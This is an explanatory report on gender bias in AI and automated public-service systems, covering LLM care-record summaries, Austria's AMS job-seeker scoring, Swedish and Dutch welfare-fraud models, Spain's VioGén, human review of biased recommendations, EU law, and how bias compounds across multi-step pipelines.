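Gemma used the word "text" more often for women because it tended to begin by saying that the text described a woman's needs, whereas it said directly that a man had them. "Despite" often introduced a statement that a woman was coping with her impairments. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had a "complex medical history", but described the woman as a 78-year-old "living alone in a town house". In another, it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote "health complications" for the woman.

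Gemma seems to have produced these differences mostly by leaving out problems recorded in women's notes, rather than by adding illnesses to men's summaries. Rickman searched the summaries for diagnoses that were missing from the original notes and found only 18 across all four models. He found similar differences when he repeated the test with about 400 artificial case notes.

BART, one of the older models, also sometimes added a sentence to the woman's summary saying that she made unwise decisions about her care, but left it out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. These counts are too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but even one such sentence could influence how a care worker sees someone.

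A Gemma model favored women in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's hiring test, but models from the same family can evidently still understate women's needs in care records.

### From a milder summary to less care

Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that makes a woman's needs look smaller could reduce the help she gets. Several things would have to happen first, and Rickman tested only the first of them:

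| Step | Did Rickman test it? |
|---|---|
| The model describes a woman's needs more mildly than a man's | Yes; Gemma did and Llama 3 did not |
| A care worker relies on the summary instead of reading the full notes | No |
| The worker judges her needs to be smaller or less urgent | No, though he cites research that the presentation of records affects decisions |
| Meeting her in person does not correct that impression | No |
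| She receives less care, or waits longer for it | No |

The later steps are plausible because the main reason to use such a tool is to save workers from reading long records, and a worker who sees only the summary cannot notice what is missing. Rickman expects a face-to-face assessment to correct some first impressions but thinks relying on it entirely would be optimistic. A manager who uses summaries to decide whom to assess first could also delay a woman's care before anyone meets her.

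The average difference in health words was small, so most women might lose nothing. The risk is greater when a summary omits something serious. In one pair, the man's summary mentioned a bad fall and a broken bone in his neck, while the woman's referred only to her "current situation" and healthcare needs. Researchers could measure the effect on care by giving social workers one version of each summary at random and asking how many hours of help the person needs and how soon.

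Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific treatment such as a mastectomy, because swapping the gender would have changed their meaning. Good summaries of such records should often differ between women and men, and a model that wrote identical ones could leave out information a care worker needs.

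## How have automated systems in public services affected women?

Public agencies use automated scores to decide which unemployed people to train, which benefit claimants to investigate and which victims of violence to protect. In several European systems, being a woman changed a person's score or her chance of being wrongly investigated. Whether a low score hurt a woman depended on how the agency used it.

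### Austria's forecast of who would find work

Austria's public employment service, AMS, began testing a model in November 2018 that predicted each unemployed person's chance of finding work. Its inputs were gender, age, citizenship, education, health, care duties, occupation, employment history and the local labour market. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, an analysis of the official documents, AMS planned to use the predictions to sort people into three groups. The high group was for people with more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next seven months, and the low group was for those with less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work in the next two years. Everyone else would go into the middle group.

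AMS intended to spend the most on the middle group. It expected people in the high group to find work without much help, and in its experience expensive programmes did little for people in the low group. It would offer the low group counselling from outside organisations. An adviser would see the score and make the final decision.

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published an example of the short-term calculation. The score starts at 0.10, and the model adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each characteristic. It then converts the total into a probability:

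chance of work = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The model's starting point was a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, no more than compulsory schooling, good health and a steady record of service work, living in a region with a strong labour market. Being a woman subtracted 0.14. Care duties, which the model counted only for women, subtracted another 0.15.

| Person | Score | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
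| Man at the starting point | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman, otherwise identical | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |
| Man with unemployment in one of the past four years | 0.75 | 68% |
| Woman, otherwise identical to him | 0.61 | 65% |
| Woman with care duties, otherwise identical to him | 0.46 | 61% |

Being a woman lowers the estimated chance by about three percentage points. This deduction is far smaller than the 0.70 for being 50 or older, but it can still move someone across a threshold. The man with a 68% chance goes into the high group and gets little support, while the otherwise identical woman stays in the middle group, where AMS planned to spend the most. In the long-term forecast, a deduction could instead reduce a woman's support by pushing her below 25%. The published example covers only the short-term forecast, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

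The agency's chair defended the model in AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's ombud for equal treatment. He wrote that the negative numbers reflected the labour market, where in most circumstances unemployed women found work less often than comparable men. The model included care duties only for women because they affected women's chances but not men's. After a long period of unemployment, women did better than men, and the model then raised their scores. As a result, women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the low group and especially the high one.

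If that is right, the deduction did not cut off support for women as a whole, as many critics had feared it would. But the letter also conceded that AMS might refuse some programmes to people with low chances, which could indirectly disadvantage legally protected groups. The chair expected special programmes and reserved budgets to limit the harm. Women would also be offered outside counselling less often. This counselling was at least twice as intensive as the agency's own, but he expected services for women to make up for the difference.

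*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* disputes the claim that the model simply captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. AMS could lawfully collect data on how employers recruit, but the model used no such data, so it treated the effects of employers' discrimination as characteristics of the job seeker. The paper also warns of a feedback loop. If people with low scores get less support and therefore find less work, updating the model with their results will lower the scores of similar people.

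Another problem with the agency's defence is that a model can accurately predict who will find work without showing who would benefit from a course. Two women might each have a 20% chance of finding work, but training might raise one woman's chance to 50% and leave the other's unchanged. To allocate training well, AMS would need to estimate how much it would improve each person's chances.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the version of the model for young adults, using records of 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna that included their later employment. When tested on about 200 people whose records had been set aside, the rebuilt model put about a third in the wrong group. Women in the test data were more likely than men to find work, but the model exaggerated the difference. Among people who did not find work and might have needed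 support, the share wrongly rated as having high chances was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men.

These young women's scores were too high, whereas the public argument over the −0.14 would suggest they were too low. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test included so few people, all from one city. According to its letter, AMS had a rule placing everyone under 25 in the middle group, so in practice these women would not have lost support because of the error.

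When the chair wrote his letter in April 2019, AMS had sorted people by score but had not yet treated anyone differently because of it. Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its planned national launch. But the Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that the system did not breach data protection law, because advisers kept full authority to override it (Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025)).

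The victory made little practical difference, because AMS had already deleted everything connected with the project and the agency's head said it would not bring the system back (VOL.AT, *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*). The ruling also did not settle whether the model was discriminatory, which is a separate question from data protection. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, had called the model very likely illegal under anti-discrimination law.

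### Sweden's search for mistaken claims

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to check claims for a benefit that pays parents who stay home with a sick child. The model gave each applicant a risk score, and the highest scores automatically triggered an investigation. An official then decided whether the claim contained a mistake. The agency has never disclosed which inputs the model used.

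Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years asking the agency for information. The agency refused even to release figures already published in its annual reports. The reporters then found that the agency's supervisor, ISF, had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not ensure equal treatment. They asked ISF for the underlying data and received the dataset the agency had withheld.

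The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random group avoids the problem of selective labels, because it shows how often applicants in general make mistakes. In that group, women made no more mistakes than men.

The model nevertheless selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men. About 978,000 people applied that year, and women made up 56% of the random group, so a ratio of 1.5 means the model selected only about 6 in every 1,000 women and 4 in every 1,000 men. Among people who had made no mistake, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to face an investigation.

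The gap is much smaller on a measure that governments often prefer, positive predictive value, which is the share of selected people who had made a mistake. It was only 1.08 times as high for men as for women. In the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending score, a similar contrast between measures arose because the two groups reoffended at different rates. Different rates don't explain the contrast here, because women made no more mistakes than men. The model caught a larger share of women's mistakes than of men's, so women faced more of the investigations, including the unnecessary ones.

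The agency later designed its own fairness test, but the 2017 results for women would have passed it. A group fails the first step only if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random group, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men were 44% of the random group, so their share of investigations could fall almost to 22% before they failed this step. The agency would then be investigating about three and a half women for every man. A group that passes the first step skips the second, which checks how often the model was right about its members.

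The agency did not dispute Lighthouse Reports' analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also said the model was more accurate than random checks, and that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the model flagged them. When the reporters asked why it had an equal-treatment test if selection did no harm, the agency replied only that it had considered one "appropriate".

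An investigation can be a burden even when the official reaches the right decision. The agency sent the highest-scoring applicants to investigators who look for deliberate fraud, although the model could not distinguish fraud from an honest mistake. The agency's own fraud estimates also counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without establishing what the parent had intended. Raising the threshold to four days would have reduced the estimated share of faulty applications that were fraudulent from nearly a quarter to just over 6%.

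The results cover one benefit in one year, and nobody outside the agency can say why the model selected more women. The reporters received separate figures for gender and foreign background, so they could not check whether women with a foreign background fared worst. This is a serious gap in the evidence because people with a foreign background were close to 2.5 times as likely to be selected as other applicants.

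Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025, and the welfare agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because it was no longer in use (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)). The welfare agency said it had suspended the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency had no plans to bring the model back, since it now received absence data directly from employers, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

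The agency still uses risk scoring. Since October 2025, it has used a profile built from fixed rules to find people who may have worked while receiving sickness benefit, and the government has asked it to consider developing more profiles. The evaluation plan in Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) lists the share of checks that find an error, the money saved and the cost. It lists no comparison of women and men, so the evaluation could show that the profile is efficient but miss a gap like the one in the parental benefit.

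### Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's welfare checks

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients to decide whom to call in for an investigation. Its model had 315 inputs, including gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. Journalists from WIRED and Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, the data behind it and its operators' handbook. They concluded that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender, according to the introduction to their series, reposted by *i am not number* (2023). Rotterdam had stopped using the system in 2021, the year its auditors warned that it could produce biased results.

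In Rotterdam, the journalists had a working copy of the model, so they could change a person's characteristics and see how the score changed. They had no record of what later investigations found, so they could show that gender affected the score, but not how often the model wrongly flagged women. In Sweden, they had the results of the investigations but not the model.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system from the start. Its model, Smart Check, flagged new welfare applications that might contain errors, and caseworkers investigated them. The developers used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier claims, and left out gender and nationality. The city tested the model for bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the model.

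MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the results in 2025. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, which largely removed the gap in tests. But when the city tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications, and the city ended the project.

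The reversal may have happened because the new applicants differed from the people in the training data, whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. A correction that balances errors in one set of records may not balance them in another. Amsterdam discovered the problem because it kept measuring errors during the pilot, and it could stop before the model was in routine use.

### Spain's forecast of repeat violence

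Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer answers questions about matters such as threats, weapons and earlier assaults. The system turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low, but they seldom do.

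VioGén's errors can harm a woman when it scores her risk too low. An external audit in 2022 by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, found that only about one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 received it. In 2024 The New York Times reported on an official review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women, or 56%, at the two lowest risk levels.

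The scores may still have had some value. About 83% of the women with active cases in 2024 were at those two levels, so the killings were less common there than the number of women would suggest, though the comparison is rough because the killings took place over many years. But when most women are in the lowest categories, even a small risk for each can add up to more than half of the deaths. A system that ranks women fairly well can therefore still leave many of those who will be killed with little protection.

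In January 2025 the Interior Ministry introduced VioGén 2, which removed the lowest risk level, "unappreciated." Every woman with an active case is now rated at least low risk. How much this helps depends on what the police do for women at that level.

VioGén assesses only women, so an auditor can't compare its error rates for women and men. The relevant comparison is with the judgement of officers who don't have the system, or with a different threshold for offering protection.

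### Wrongful investigations and missing help

An agency can count its wrongful investigations, because each one ends with a finding that the claim was correct. Wrongly withheld help is harder to detect. If AMS had refused a woman a course and she had stayed unemployed, nobody could have known whether the course would have helped her find work. The police may learn that they underestimated the danger a man posed only if he attacks again and someone reports it.

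The two kinds of error also harm different parties. Achterhold and colleagues point out that unnecessary support costs the employment service money, while the job seeker is the one harmed when she does not get support she needed. An agency under pressure to save money therefore has a reason to worry more about giving unnecessary support. AMS says it set its thresholds so that uncertain cases would fall into the middle group, which favoured the job seeker. The case for such caution is much stronger in police protection, because a woman may be killed if a patrol she needed is not sent, whereas an unnecessary patrol takes up some officers' time.

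Appeals are badly suited to correcting either error. A Swedish parent whose claim was correct keeps her benefit, so she has no adverse decision to appeal, and winning would not make up for the lost time and worry the investigation caused. She also can't tell from her own case that the model selects women more often. Lighthouse Reports needed data on thousands of people to establish that, and the agency had refused to release it.

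Someone who is denied help may have even less to contest. Austrian job seekers have no legal right to a particular course or type of counselling, so a woman who disagreed with her adviser could complain only to a manager or an ombudsperson. In 2019 AMS told job seekers which group they had been placed in only if they asked. A Spanish woman can ask the police to reassess her risk or ask a court for a protection order, but she has to recognise that the first assessment was too low, and she may have little time to get it changed.

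## Does human review catch biased recommendations?

The claim that bias will grow as people step back from decisions assumes that people would otherwise correct it. In most experiments, biased recommendations have influenced reviewers' choices. But at a Danish recruitment agency, recruiters chose a more balanced group of candidates than the software recommended.

### Degrees of oversight

A person has the most control when they make the decision and treat the system's output as advice. With case-by-case approval, the system proposes every decision and a person accepts or rejects each one. With review by exception, most decisions take effect automatically, and a person sees only cases that the system flags or someone appeals. With monitoring, a person watches only totals, such as monthly selection rates, and steps in if they look wrong.

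Different forms of human review catch different mistakes. If a system flags only low-confidence cases, reviewers never see its high-confidence errors. Someone who monitors selection rates by gender could notice a gap that a colleague approving one case at a time would miss, but could not correct a wrong decision about an individual applicant.

Survey results differ on how much people review AI's hiring decisions. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes a 2026 survey of about 1,000 hiring managers in which nearly 80% used AI, but only 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Another 19% said it screened out some candidates using rules set by people. Yet MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 65% of employers say AI rejects some applicants before any human review. In an earlier survey,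 reported in HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process*, only 26% of companies required human oversight of every rejection.

Differences in wording probably explain part of the conflict. A manager whose software rejects everyone without a required licence could describe this as either a rule set by people or an automatic rejection. Comparable figures for lending and benefits are scarce, and practice varies. Software made every approval and pricing decision at the US lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied, while Sweden's benefits model selected claims for officials to investigate.

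### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested racial bias rather than gender bias in *No Thoughts Just AI*, and all their candidates were men. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

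Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations from simulated AI systems that had different degrees of bias. The table shows the results for the better-paid jobs:

| AI advice | Recommendations favouring white men | Chance that a participant chose mostly white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours white men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
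| Always favours white men | 100% | 90% |
| Always favours the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be strongly influenced by them.

The experiment made the AI system's advice unusually easy to follow. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by accepting the system's choice. Each participant also saw only two sets of recommendations from biased systems, too few to reveal a pattern. Reviewers might resist more if following the advice meant passing over a stronger candidate.

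In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested for bias by gender and nationality. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants for a job or a loan in each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in a work task or repaid more money. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with no AI system, a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

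Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair system, and they favoured men when they used the generic one. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory generic one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate. The generic system's display also showed how much gender had counted for or against each applicant.

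Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. A reviewer can therefore reject much of what a system recommends and still adopt some of its bias.

### Learning a system's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a biased system changes how people judge cases on their own. The main experiment did not involve gender. Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

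An initial group of 50 people judging faces answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time, because leaning towards the more common answer helped it predict noisy human labels. A new group of 50 then judged faces, saw the model's answer each time and could change their own. They answered "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the model, and 61% of their first answers were "more sad" by the last round. They gave those first answers before seeing the model's, so they had learned the bias rather than merely copied it.

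In another of their experiments, participants saw six photographs, of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

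When the published figures are added up by gender, men's share of choices across all races rose from 53.7% before the pictures to 58.4% afterwards. Asian women accounted for about two-thirds of the corresponding fall in women's share. The experiment had only 100 participants, and it measured their choices soon after they saw the pictures, so the effect may not last. If it does, a recruiter who works with a biased system for months could become a less independent check on it.

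Working with a system can make people's own judgements more accurate as well as more biased. In a task about the direction of moving dots, participants who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves.

### Influence against a stereotype

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested whether this kind of influence could help a woman. The 672 participants read résumés from Jennifer and John, two equally qualified graduates applying for a job as a financial analyst, then evaluated each in writing with an AI assistant that suggested short phrases. The suggestions about John were always neutral. Those about Jennifer were neutral in one group, stressed warmth in another, and in the third stressed traits stereotypically associated with men, such as confidence and ambition.

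Participants accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions, and their descriptions of Jennifer changed accordingly. The effects on their decisions were smaller:

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Chose to hire Jennifer | Her suggested salary | John's suggested salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41% | $64,132 | $65,116 |
| Warm | 39% | $64,174 | $64,845 |
| Confident and ambitious | 44% | $64,446 | $64,802 |

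The differences in hiring were not statistically significant. The pay gap was $984 with neutral suggestions and $356 with confident ones, and the smaller gap was not significant. Liu and colleagues tested each group separately, so this doesn't prove that the suggestions closed the gap. The gap was also smaller with the stereotypically feminine suggestions than with the neutral ones.

Participants who received the confident suggestions were less likely to say they would enjoy working with Jennifer. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a possible backlash against a woman who does not fit the stereotype. But that version of the assistant could also suggest criticisms such as "less approachable in group settings", which may have directly made her seem less likeable.

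The participants were writing evaluations rather than checking a system's decisions, but the experiment shows that AI can shape a reviewer's judgement before it makes a recommendation. Most participants seemed unaware that the suggestions were meant to change how they saw Jennifer. An employer could use such a tool to counter a stereotype, or could unintentionally reinforce one.

### Why reviewers miss bias

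Time pressure may be one reason reviewers fail to catch biased recommendations, since a hurried reviewer has little chance to form her own view before seeing the recommendation. Wilson and colleagues chose their four-minute limit to resemble real screening, but they had no group with more time, so their experiment cannot show how much the limit mattered.

The evidence that people defer to AI is stronger. In the experiment with faces, people changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI system disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when another person did. When Glickman and Sharot presented other people's answers as coming from AI, people changed their own 32% of the time, so the label alone made them much more willing to defer.

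A reviewer's own bias is a separate problem. In the Joint Research Centre study, professionals' preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices just as much with an AI system as without one. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Telling a biased reviewer to trust the system less could make decisions more biased if the system is fairer than the reviewer.

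Even a careful and impartial reviewer may not see enough cases to notice a bias. Take the earlier hiring example, in which a model selects 40% of women and 50% of men. From a batch of 20 women and 20 men, it would select eight women and ten men on average. But in nearly a third of such batches, it would select at least as many women as men by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance, a reviewer would need records of about 390 women and 390 men.

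Each rejection may also look reasonable by itself, because the reviewer sees a woman's résumé and a low score, but not the score the same résumé would have received under a man's name.

### When recruiters narrowed the gap

Review might be more effective under better conditions. In many experiments, the reviewers are members of the public with a few minutes, no training and no records of earlier decisions. Professionals with time, authority and statistics on each group could do better. The best evidence that review can help comes from people doing their normal jobs.

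*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an algorithm recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. A recruiter then decided whom to contact about the job, and could ignore the list or search for other people.

The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, as in an impact ratio. For the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters checked the recommendations, the results were:

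| Group of candidates | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top recommendations | 0.71 |
| People the recruiter contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| People the recruiter then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Everyone the recruiter contacted | 0.85 |

These ratios do not account for qualifications, so a figure below 1 may partly reflect the kinds of jobs on offer. But all four cover the same vacancies, which makes the improvement from 0.71 to 0.85 fairly convincing. When recruiters ignored the recommendations altogether, the ratio was 0.81. That comparison is weaker because recruiters chose when to do this, often based on the industry or how hard the job was to fill.

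Recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or stated gender, so they probably did not correct the gap by deliberately counting women. They may have looked for different qualities than the algorithm selected for. Gender balance improved as recruiters paid candidates closer attention, with the ratio rising from 0.73 among those they viewed to 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies from candidates.

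Experience does not guarantee good review. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given a higher-quality AI system, which he called "falling asleep at the wheel." Evidence that brief training helps is limited. Wilson and colleagues found that taking a test of unconscious racial associations before screening could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit a job's racial stereotype by 13%, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

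None of these studies gave reviewers selection rates by gender, so they don't show how well that would work. Amsterdam's welfare pilot, in which the city tracked errors for each group, is a promising precedent. FINDHR, a research project on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, has developed a protocol for monitoring equality after a system goes into use, according to WIDE+ (2025). Group-level figures can reveal a gap but not which rejected women the system misjudged, so fixing the gap may require changing the system rather than overriding it more often.

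### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. From 2 December 2027, the article will apply to systems such as those for hiring and credit, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

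Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, and to override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority (Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*).

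These duties address several of the weaknesses found in the experiments, but awareness of automation bias would not help when a reviewer overrides a fair system to suit their own preferences. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is also hard to say when oversight counts as effective. A regulator can more easily check that a system has a stop button than whether reviewers would know when to press it.

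Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Organisations relying on an exception must provide safeguards, which may include the right to have a person intervene, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

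An employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every rejection without reading it. A decision still counts as solely automated if nobody takes a meaningful and active part in it (Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*). The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with its own rules, which use a similar test of "meaningful human involvement".

A person can take a meaningful part in a decision without making it less biased, as happened in the Joint Research Centre study. The right to human intervention also applies to only one decision at a time. A woman who uses it may get a fairer hearing, but, like an appeal, it cannot by itself reveal a gap between women and men.

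## Why might bias grow when a system acts over many steps?

A recruiting agent makes several decisions about each job applicant, while a scoring model makes only one, so a small gender gap at each step could add up to a large one. In *When AI Met Gender*, Seo and Chung argue that AI absorbs gender bias from existing data and can amplify it in "a self-reinforcing vicious cycle", but this is a theory and they don't measure the effect. Bias could grow in several ways, each of which depends on assumptions that may not hold.

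### Repeated filtering

Suppose women pass each stage of a hiring process at 95% of men's rate. If every stage adds a new penalty, the ratios multiply:

| Stages | Women's overall rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.77 |

A five-stage process can fail the four-fifths rule even when each stage easily passes it. Under that rule, women's pass rate should be at least 80% of men's. If 50% of men and 47.5% of women pass each stage, about 31 of every 1,000 men get through all five, compared with 24 of every 1,000 women, which is about 77% of the men's rate.

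Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, proved that the ratios multiply in a two-stage process. A suited person's chance of being hired is the chance of getting an interview times the chance of getting the job once interviewed, so:

overall ratio = ratio at the interview stage × ratio among those interviewed

Both ratios must include only people who would do the job well. That condition is hard to meet at the first stage, which may judge something other than suitability for the job. A woman could be well suited to a job but have a poor résumé because nobody advised her on writing one. If this happens to women more often than to men, a screen that treats equally good résumés equally could still reject well-suited women more often than well-suited men.

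The stages can also offset each other. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply for two jobs. If the interview stage triples the minority's relative chances and the hiring stage cuts them to a third, the minority can expect 0.2 of the two jobs, or 10%, which matches its share of the applicants. But a later stage can't always make up for an earlier one. If only one minority candidate gets an interview, the employer can hire at most one person from the minority.

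A second stage adds no further bias if it only repeats the first. For example, if one program rejects everyone who scores below 85 and another applies the same cut-off to the same scores, the second rejects no one else.

A first stage that is biased against women can even raise their success rate at the next stage. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and each group includes 200 excellent candidates and 300 good ones. A biased screen passes all the excellent and good men, but only the excellent women and half of the good ones. Interviewers who ignore gender then hire 60% of the excellent candidates and 20% of the good ones. They hire about 43% of the women they interview and 36% of the men.

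| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the screen | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
| Hired | 180 | 150 | 0.83 |

The interviewers hire 43% of the women they see and 36% of the men. The rate for women is higher only because the screen has already removed half of the good female candidates, not because the interviewers favour women. The overall gap is smaller after the interviews than before, but 30 women have still lost jobs they would otherwise have got.

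Filtering can also compound a gap against men. If two stages each favored women by the 13% that Wang and colleagues found in post-trained models, men would pass both at 78% of the rate for women.

Testing each stage of a system separately may miss bias that appears when the stages are combined. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that components that are fair in isolation can form an unfair system, and that seemingly unfair components can form a fair one. Suppose two tests each pass half of all men and half of all women. If the same men pass both tests, but women's results on the two are unrelated, 50% of men pass both and only 25% of women do. An auditor who gave each test to all applicants and compared pass rates would find no gender gap on either test.

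### Judgements passed from step to step

An agent often works from its own earlier output instead of the original documents. If its notes leave out a woman's promotion and it ranks candidates from those notes, it cannot take the promotion into account. Gemma's milder summaries of women's care needs could cause the same problem if another program used them to set priorities.

Passing on a mistake is not the same as amplifying it. Suppose a first step gives a man 75 points and an equally good woman 73. The final gap depends on what the second step does:

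| Second step | Gap in final score |
|---|---|
| Reads the résumés afresh, without bias | 0 |
| Averages a fresh, unbiased score with the first score | 1 |
| Copies the first score | 2 |
| Starts from the first score and takes off 2 more points for the woman | 4 |

Only the last arrangement amplifies the bias. This could realistically happen when AI both writes and screens résumés, because a model's wording and its scoring can each disadvantage women.

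Later decision-makers can also rely on judgements made by other organisations. Bower and colleagues give the example of parole, where the board may see both a defendant's risk score and the sentence. If the score influenced the sentence, the board could treat one judgement as two pieces of evidence. Bias that passes between organisations is harder to correct than bias within one company's hiring process. According to *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (2023), engineers can work step by step through a process with a single defined outcome, but it is hard to determine how one institution's discrimination affects another's decisions.

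### Learning from its own choices

A system has no data on how the people it rejected would have done, which is known as the selective labels problem. This problem can become a feedback loop when the system retrains on the results of its own selections.

Consider an employer whose applicants, men and women alike, have a 60% chance of doing the job well. It has records of 200 men but only 10 women. Its model recommends members of a group as long as at least half of the group's past hires did well. Whether it goes on recommending women depends on how those first ten happened to perform:

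| First ten women | Estimated success rate | What happens next | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 did well | 40% | The employer hires no more women | 40% |
| 8 did well | 80% | It hires 100 more, and 60 do well | 62% |

An employer that overestimates women's success rate keeps hiring women and corrects the estimate as it sees how they do. If the estimate is too low, the employer stops hiring women and gets no new results that could correct it. Such an underestimate is more likely when few women are on record. If the true success rate is 60% for both men and women, chance alone would put the observed rate below 50% about 17% of the time for ten women, but only about 0.2% of the time for 200 men. An employer can therefore stop hiring women even if no one is prejudiced.

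Hiring some women despite the low estimate would break the loop. If the employer hired ten more women, about six would do well, which would bring the record to 10 out of 20 and make women eligible again. A real model would rarely use such a crude rule, but it could make the same mistake about applicants with a career break or a degree that few past employees had.

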